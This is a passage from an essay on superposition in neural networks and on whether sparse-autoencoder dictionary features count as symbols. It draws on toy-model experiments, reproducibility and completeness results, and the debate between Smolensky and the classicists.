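In a larger experiment with 400 features and 30 hidden units, Elhage and colleagues found features arranged in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsities, as well as in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. They suspected that these neat shapes were partly due to their small model.

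### How many features fit

Interference is harder to avoid in two dimensions than in many, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03. If 50 features are active there, each with a value of 1, their combined interference on another feature is typically about √(50/1,000), or 0.22. A modest negative bias can remove most of this interference.

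Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the number of hidden units, *m*. Although the features were all alike, in narrow networks some had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, so the network did not represent them. Even so, the network always represented more features than it had units. The number of represented features grew with the width until, at a critical width, the network represented all of them. Beyond this width, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*.

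Guo and colleagues estimate that the critical width grows in proportion to E log(*n*/E), where E is the average number of active features. Doubling E from 50 to 100 would require a network about 1.7 times as wide. With E at 50, doubling the total number of features, *n*, to 20,000 would raise the estimate by only 13%. When some features occur more often than others, the network represents the frequent ones first. If this carries over to language models, a small model may have no direction for a rare concept.

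### Why unrelated things share a unit

The hidden units in these networks are linear, so rotating all the directions in W together leaves the outputs the same. If a non-linear function acts on each hidden unit separately, rotation generally changes the outputs. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A ReLU on the hidden units doesn't change either one. If we rotate the directions by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the ReLU turns the second into (0.71, 0). The dot product of this pattern with each direction is 0.5, so it reads as half of each feature. Directions that line up with units avoid this distortion, so aligning features with units can reduce the network's error.

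When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer, many units came to represent a single feature. As the features became sparser, more units became polysemantic, and a single network could contain both kinds. They also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 hidden units. Many of the polysemantic units in these networks had a large weight from one feature and small weights from others. Their strongest activations would therefore seem to come from one feature, while weaker ones would have mixed causes. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found much the same pattern in the neurons of language models.

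The toy networks also suggest why the things that share a unit are so often unrelated. The networks gave features that tended to occur together directions at right angles where there was room, and tended to give features that never occurred together opposing directions. Sharing causes the least interference between things that rarely appear in the same input. For example, a network that stores cats and cars in the same units seldom confuses them if few pictures show both.

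### Two senses of superposition

Smolensky used "superposition" in a different sense. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) restates his 1990 definition: a network represents a conjunction by superposition if the pattern for "*p* and *q*" is the sum of the pattern for *p* and the pattern for *q*. This definition does not specify how many things the network can represent. In the tensor product code for AB and BA, four pairings of a letter with a position used four units and four directions at right angles, so the patterns were sums but the network had enough units to keep the pairings separate. A third position brought the number of pairings to six, and the letters began to interfere. Smolensky's "graceful saturation" is thus an early description of feature superposition, which is what Elhage and colleagues mean by "superposition".

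Both senses concern activity patterns, unlike the superpositional storage in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's networks, which concerns weights.

### Two accounts of what a unit means

Smolensky and Elhage's group agree that concepts don't generally have their own units, but they disagree about what the units represent. In Smolensky's coffee example, each unit stands for a definite property, such as a burnt odour, and the pattern for coffee changes depending on whether the coffee is in a cup, in a can or on a tree. If superposition explains the pattern, coffee has the same direction in all three contexts, and the rest of the pattern varies because of other features with their own directions. Each unit's activation is then the sum of contributions from many features, and the unit has no meaning of its own.

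The superposition account is in one respect closer to localism than to Smolensky. Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature, but their working definition is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They also suggest that real networks imperfectly simulate much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit. If so, the one-unit-per-concept scheme that Smolensky rejected in hypothesis (9) describes a hypothetical network that the real one approximates. Classicists could also welcome a constituent that stays the same in every context, though it would not be physically present on its own.

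However, the features could be Smolensky's fine-grained properties rather than everyday concepts. Each property would have a direction instead of a unit, and the concept of coffee would be a changing combination of these fixed directions. This would be consistent with his claim about concepts but not with his claim about units.

### What would tell them apart

Smolensky's account and the superposition account both predict that coffee's pattern changes with context, so observing this change can't distinguish them. A better test is to estimate the directions from some contexts and use them to predict the patterns in others. The superposition account gains support if the directions for coffee, liquid and porcelain, estimated from other scenes, add up to the pattern for a new cup of coffee. If every new context requires another direction, such as "coffee touching porcelain" or "coffee in a tin",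 the fixed directions are just a list of Smolensky's varying patterns.

The inputs that activate a unit are also evidence for which account is right. On Smolensky's view they should share a property, such as the burnt odour common to coffee and burnt toast, whereas on the superposition account they may share nothing. If the groupings are partly accidental, a network trained from a different random start may group different things. A critic could always say that seemingly unrelated inputs share a property we have no word for, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested in 1988, but this is less convincing if the rest of the network treats those inputs differently.

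Errors may be the most distinctive evidence of superposition. In the pentagon, two particular features together make a particular third one appear, for reasons unrelated to their meanings. Interference also lets an attacker disturb an important feature with small changes to the input. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Other theories also explain this vulnerability, so it is uncertain how much superposition contributes to it in real networks.

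### Evidence from real models

A common argument for superposition is that language models store facts about more people than they have neurons. This argument is weaker than it seems because it assumes that each person needs a separate feature. A network could instead represent a person as a combination of shared features, such as nationality and occupation, as Hinton's family-tree network did.

Klindt and colleagues tested whether activity patterns add up in a trained vision network. They generated pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of both together, and found that the patterns for the first two summed to approximately the pattern for the third. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat. They also found that the pattern for a pink ball minus the pattern for a ball roughly equaled the pattern for a pink elephant minus the pattern for an elephant. They conclude that "pink"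 has a direction that does not depend on context.

This looks like a direct reply to the coffee example, but they tested additivity on only ten sets of pictures, and pink is a favourable case because it looks much the same on a ball and on an elephant, whereas liquid coffee and coffee beans look very different. Klindt and colleagues also give a proof that networks can recover the hidden variables behind their data in linear form, but it assumes that the data come from such variables, which they acknowledge is controversial.

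Feature directions that are not at right angles do not prove that a network has more features than dimensions. Bau contrasts the toy model with 2024 work by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch, who argued that the ordinary dot product is the wrong way to measure angles in a language model. They replaced it with one adjusted for how the model's output vectors vary. Under this measure, concepts that can change independently, such as male or female and English or French, should be at right angles. But the correction cannot account for superposition, since five directions in two dimensions can't all be at right angles on any such measure. Whether a network has superposition therefore depends on how many features it has, and nobody can count a real model's features without first deciding what a feature is.

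In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) looked for indirect evidence of superposition. Researchers often compare two networks by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. Liu and colleagues show that if both networks represent the same 1,000 features on 100 units, using unrelated random directions, they would score only about 100/1,000, or 0.1. In simulations, two heavily compressed networks with identical features sometimes scored lower than two less compressed networks that shared only some of their features. For pretrained vision and language models, comparing features extracted by sparse autoencoders gave higher scores than comparing raw activations, as expected if the models were in superposition.

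They describe the result as consistent with superposition in real systems, which seems as strong a claim as the evidence supports. Superposition would also be a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's answer to Fodor and Lepore, because the distances between patterns would depend partly on how each network packs its features.

A concept might also have several fixed directions. Adding two items' patterns together loses their order. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024, *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*) discuss codes that preserve the order by applying a matrix A to one pattern before adding it to the other. "Duck" then has the direction *v* in one position and A*v* in the other, so a search for features would find two duck features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features and leave open whether real networks have them. Echo features would be a middle case between the two accounts, because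 the direction for "duck" would change with the duck's role, but the same matrix would apply to every animal.

### Circles and curves

Some features seem to span more than one direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week as points around one circle and the months of the year as points around another. They also found that models use these circles to work out, for example, which day is two days after Monday.

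Placing the days of the week evenly around a circle takes two dimensions. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 on the first axis, and Thursday and Friday both have −0.90, so that axis alone cannot distinguish the days in each pair. The second axis gives every day a different value but puts them out of order, with Thursday (0.43) between Monday (0) and Tuesday (0.78). With both axes the days keep their order, and moving two days forward is always a rotation by two sevenths of a circle. Reading the days as seven separate directions would identify each one but miss their order, which the rotation depends on.

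In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described a curved feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. To decide where to break a line of text, the model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. The curve lets the model give neighbouring counts similar patterns and distant counts quite different directions, whereas on a straight line 40 and 41 characters would differ only by a slight change in length.

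These findings are compatible with part of the linear representation hypothesis. A pattern can still be a sum of contributions from independent features, and Wattenberg and Viégas note that the curved features Engels and colleagues describe can themselves be in superposition. But a concept such as Monday is then a position on a shape rather than an amount of one direction, and that position also encodes its relation to the other days. This is closer to Churchland's view of meaning as position in a space than to either account of the unit. The patterns for coffee in a cup, a can and a tree might also lie on one connected surface. If so, a researcher who tested only for a fixed direction would find that it changes with context, and could wrongly conclude that the variation follows no simple rule.

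## Whether sparse dictionary features are symbols

If a network stores more features than it has units, researchers can't find them by inspecting one unit at a time. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each of a model's activity patterns as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called dictionary features, have recognisable meanings. Some researchers hoped that a big enough dictionary would list everything a model represents. Such a list would resemble the vocabulary of a symbol system, whereas Smolensky had argued that descriptions in terms of concepts could only be approximate.

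### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose we want to analyse one layer of GPT-2 small, whose running vector *x* has 768 entries. We record *x* for several hundred million tokens of text and train an autoencoder with, say, 49,152 features on these recordings. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, estimates how much of each feature is present:

f = σ(W_enc *x* + b_enc)

Each feature has a row of weights in W_enc. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with *x*, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets negative or small results to 0. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from these amounts:

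*x̂* = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so *x̂* is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its amount. Training reduces

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty on active features, commonly the sum of their amounts, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, 1,536 features would be enough to copy *x* exactly, one for the positive values of each entry and one for the negative values, and we would learn nothing. The penalty pushes training towards directions that can rebuild each pattern using only a few of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used a dictionary of this size in which about 42 features were active on an average token. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest amounts.

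The features come without names, so researchers label them automatically, much as Bills and colleagues labelled neurons. But they often test a label by asking a language model to predict only which new passages activate the feature, not how strongly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each label this way on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The labels scored 0.72 on average, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

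### From single features to circuits

Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. That same year, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported similar results for small Pythia models. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature activated on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers fixed that feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model's output identified the model as the bridge.

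A dictionary shows which features are active but not how some features activate others. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used circuit tracing to study this. They trained transcoder features to stand in for the neurons in a model's small networks, then calculated how much each active feature contributes to later ones, producing a graph for a single prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to features for saying "Austin". The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

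### The case for a symbolic level

If sparse dictionary learning worked perfectly, every activity pattern would be a short list of concepts with an amount for each. The concept of coffee would have the same direction whether the coffee was in a cup, in a can or on a tree. Circuit tracing would supply the laws, such as that "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". The laws would govern the same items that carry meaning, as in a classical program, and the units would only implement those items. A perfect dictionary would therefore make the model symbolic by Chalmers's definition.

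The symbols of a classical program stand for concepts, stay the same in every expression, and contain no smaller symbols. They exist regardless of who analyses the program, describe its states completely, and combine according to rules. Dictionary features could have some of these properties and lack others.

### Conceptual content

A label that predicts a feature's activity may not show that the feature stands for a concept the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with randomised weights. In many settings, labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models.

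Sparse autoencoders can find accurately labeled features even in a random transformer, probably because such a model can give the same word a similar vector each time it occurs. For example, an autoencoder can find a direction that is accurately labeled "the word percent", but the label describes a regularity in the text that the model did not learn. Average label scores therefore cannot show that a model computes with the concepts in the labels. Interventions are better evidence, and changing the bridge feature did change what the model wrote about.

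Many features also stand for things that few people would call concepts. Paulo and Belrose list one for definite articles and other words common in disclaimers and court documents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues sorted features by how reliably they reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. The word "substring" occurred in 11.3% of the labels for the most reliable features and 38.9% of those for the least reliable. A text either contains a given word fragment or doesn't, but readers don't consciously think in terms of such fragments. These features are about as fine-grained as Smolensky expected single units to be, but they are directions rather than units.

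### Sameness across contexts

A feature may be inactive where its concept is present. Paulo and Belrose give an example from David Chanin and colleagues, who called this failure feature absorption. Suppose a model represents the word "lion" as *s* + *t*, where *s* and *t* are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The direction *s* represents that a word starts with L, and *t* represents the model's other information about "lion". A dictionary with the features *s* and *t* needs both to rebuild this pattern. If its feature for "lion" is *s* + *t* instead of *t*, it needs only that one, and the penalty is lower. The feature for words starting with L is then active on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion".

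The dot product of the pattern with *s* is still 1, so a later layer can read the first letter of "lion" as easily as before. Treating this feature as a symbol would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the model had not registered the letter. Absorption is a fault in the dictionary and does not show whether the model itself has a constant representation.

Several groups have tried to correct the fault by building a hierarchy into the dictionary. In *Tree SAE* (2026), by Cao, Nhat and colleagues, a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. Earlier researchers identified parents by checking whether one feature was active whenever another was. Cao's group shows that this test made a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" the parent of a feature for politics, because the time feature was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". Their training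 procedure therefore also pushes the directions of parent and child to contribute to the same concept. They report that their dictionaries match or beat earlier ones on absorption. However, each feature has only one parent. "Lion" belongs under both "animal" and "starts with L", and neither includes the other, so the tree can guarantee only one of them.

The size of the dictionary also affects whether a concept has a constant representation. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Similarly, a small dictionary might have one feature for coffee, while a larger one has separate features for the liquid, the granules and the beans. The small dictionary would support the classicist view and the larger one would reproduce Smolensky's varying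 patterns, even though both describe the same model.

### Atomicity

The sparsity penalty favours dictionaries that merge concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, in which a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A blue square activates "blue" and "square" by 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. If the two directions are at right angles, their sum has a length of √2, so a single "blue square" feature can rebuild the pattern just as well with a penalty of about 1.41. If the dictionary has room for nine features, training will favour one for each combination of colour and shape over separate features for the six colours and shapes.

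To find out how often real features are combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary for GPT-2. It was trained to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions from about four of 2,304 new ones. The feature for Albert Einstein split into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for rugby split into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. The researchers then gave a language model the labels of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a smaller dictionary trained directly on GPT-2.

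The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so "Einstein" may also have a component of its own. A classicist can also argue that "scientist" might be related to "Einstein" as "unmarried man" is to "bachelor", without being part of it. But classical symbols have arbitrary shapes, so two symbols with related meanings need not have similar shapes. In the network, a later unit that responds to the direction for scientists will also respond to Einstein, without a separate rule that he was one. A distributed code generalises from chimpanzees to gorillas in the same way. In this respect, the features behave more like Smolensky's patterns than like the words of a language of thought.

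### Reproducibility

If dictionary features are a network's symbols, two dictionaries trained on the same network should contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries to make the average cosine between partners as high as possible, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

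Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. A single dictionary therefore omits features that researchers would want to know about.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They used a looser criterion, counting a feature as reappearing if the other dictionary had any direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Of the features in one dictionary, 52.2% reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and 9.8% in 5% or fewer. The stable features contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable features had little effect on either, even when the researchers removed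 four times as many as they had of the stable ones.

Although the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, as a group they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every dictionary. The researchers reproduced this in an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe a plane equally well. For example, north and east work as well as north-east and north-west. Different dictionaries could also divide up a curved feature, such as the circle of weekdays, in different ways. Gerasimov and his co-authors do not claim that this explains every unstable feature.

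The amount of agreement depends on the kind of autoencoder.

| Autoencoder for GPT-2, layer 7 | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of amounts | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 64 largest amounts | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| The same, trained for several values of *k* at once | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

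Longer training did not eliminate the unstable features, whose share in the main setting levelled off at about 8%. Reproducibility did distinguish a trained model from a random one, unlike label scores. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share collapsed while many labels still scored well. The evidence that features reflect something in the model itself is therefore much stronger for the half that keep reappearing than for the rest.

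### Completeness

Researchers can measure what a dictionary leaves out by replacing the model's original activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and seeing how much the prediction error rises. The table gives the results of Leask and his co-authors for one layer of GPT-2. The last column compares this rise with the rise from replacing the layer's activations with zeros.

| Features in the dictionary | Squared error | Share of the damage that remains |
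|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 8.5% |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 5.8% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 3.5% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 2.2% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 2.0% |

The percentages look small because they are relative to zeroing the running vector, which destroys everything the model has computed up to that point. Another 2024 result gives a better idea of the loss. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI put the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

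Adding features can capture some of what a dictionary misses. Leask and colleagues showed this by stitching, or inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, whereas those with one made it worse because the same information was counted twice. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Larger dictionaries have gaps too. Templeton's group reported that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in a dictionary of 34 million features.

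Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features removed 2.7 percentage points of the remaining damage, but doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 removed only 0.2, so bigger dictionaries may not close the gap. A dictionary with one feature for every possible input would be complete but would explain nothing.

These results are what we would expect if Smolensky's hypothesis (8c) is true, since dictionaries give approximate descriptions that improve only by becoming much longer. But the results do not prove the hypothesis, because some of the error may come from the encoder, which is only a single step of weighted sums. A better encoder might find an exact description.

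Hypothesis (8c) is also about laws, but reconstruction error only measures how well the features describe states. Circuit tracing comes closer to testing it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that used features in place of neurons, and it gave the same top prediction as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To make the two models match on a particular prompt, they had to add correction terms that have no interpretation. They also took the attention patterns from the original model, so their graphs don't explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

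### Combination by rule

A list of active features does not specify how they fit together, which was Chalmers's objection to lists of active concepts. A dictionary for lists of numbers can avoid this problem by having a separate feature for each number in each position, but Zhang and McCoy object that this takes many features and fails to capture how those features are related. For lists of six numbers chosen from 20, it takes 120 features, whereas a code that combines numbers with positions needs only 20 number vectors and six position vectors.

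A dictionary of this kind can also hide the structure of the code it describes. In the tensor product code for two letters on four units, A in first position is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and A in second position is (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0). Their dot product is 0, so a researcher comparing directions would find them no more similar than two unrelated features. To see that they share a letter, the researcher has to look for fillers and roles, as McCoy's group did with DISCOVER.

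The difficulty is smaller in a transformer, where each token has its own list of active features, but it returns when a model combines information from a whole sentence into one vector, such as the one at the full stop.

Circuit-tracing graphs raise a similar problem. A graph in which "Texas" activates "Austin" resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's network of labelled nodes, where every inference needs its own connection, more than their tape machine with its general rule. Each graph shows how the model got one answer, so a question about Dallas and a question about Oakland need separate graphs. Researchers could look for a general procedure behind many graphs, but the features alone do not provide one. Even a constant, atomic, reproducible and complete dictionary would therefore give us a very large local network. That would count against Smolensky's rejection of hypothesis (9) but would not satisfy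 Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith argued in 2024 that much of this research assumed more than its evidence supported. He thinks there is good evidence for the weak hypothesis, that models represent many things as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent everything this way. If that is true and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand, a complete list of features would fully describe the model, and we could check its safety by reading the list.

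Smith gives several reasons to doubt this. A loop counter has a clear function in a program but corresponds to nothing in the input, so a label based on input texts would miss it. A feature may also do different jobs in different circuits. In small models, he found features that marked whether a noun was singular or plural in one circuit, although the texts that most activated them suggested something narrower. And finding a feature for Arabic text shows that a model recognises Arabic, but not how it does so.

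His most general argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can have knowledge without a state that represents it. A chess program that searches hundreds of moves ahead may choose the stronger of two moves without any state that represents why it is stronger. Similarly, a network's knowledge of how a knight moves might consist only of the way its weights make it respond, and even a perfect catalogue of its active features could omit that knowledge. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had made a related point about beliefs stored in shared weights.

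Smith still used the method in his own work. He distinguished finding examples from giving guarantees. A feature for deception would be worth finding even if we could never be sure that a dictionary had captured every such feature. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition".

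Williams and colleagues defend this attitude more fully. They argue that feature splitting is a problem only if one assumes that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is real, and researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, understanding and control. Joshi and colleagues agree that the evidence does not show that a set of features is unique, but do not think usefulness on the tested prompts is enough. They want researchers to state which intervention a claim concerns and under what conditions it should carry over.

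I find this defence convincing if we treat the features as a tool, but it gives up the analogy with symbols, because a machine running a program uses the program's symbols. If we choose features to suit our purposes, we still have to intervene on each one to test whether the model uses it.

### Concepts a model can put into words

In July 2026 *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a different way to look for conceptual states, which starts from the words a model can output and works backwards. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the running vector would change the model's final vector at the same and later positions, and average this over 1,000 prompts. They combine the result with the model's stored output vectors to get one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing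 the running vector along that direction tends to make the model more likely to output the token at some point. Averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from the use of a word in one particular context.

They found that only about 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at a time, which together accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's vectors for various concepts into a part made of the word directions, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part for another concept's, scaled up to the same size as the remainder, brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping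 the remainder did so in 5%.

What the model puts into this vocabulary depends on the task. The model could work out 3² − 2 on request while copying an unrelated sentence, and "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, the model read a passage that had to continue with an adjective. The direction for "adjective" was prominent when the model was asked which part of speech would come next, but not when it was asked for the next word, although it answered with an adjective. Most speakers likewise use adjectives correctly without thinking of the word "adjective", which Smolensky would attribute to the intuitive processor rather than the conscious rule interpreter. The researchers also report that when they suppressed these directions, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

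These directions are closer to symbols than dictionary features are in some ways. Each already corresponds to a word, so it needs no labelling, and researchers calculate the directions instead of learning them from a random start. But there are more directions than dimensions, so the same activity pattern can be written as a sum of them in many ways. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The active words also form an unordered list, so the objection about who did what to whom applies here too.

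Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of a language model's activity that it can report accounts for less than 10% of the variance in its activations. If that part is the best candidate for a symbolic level, then most of the model's activity lies outside that level, including information that it uses to choose its next word.
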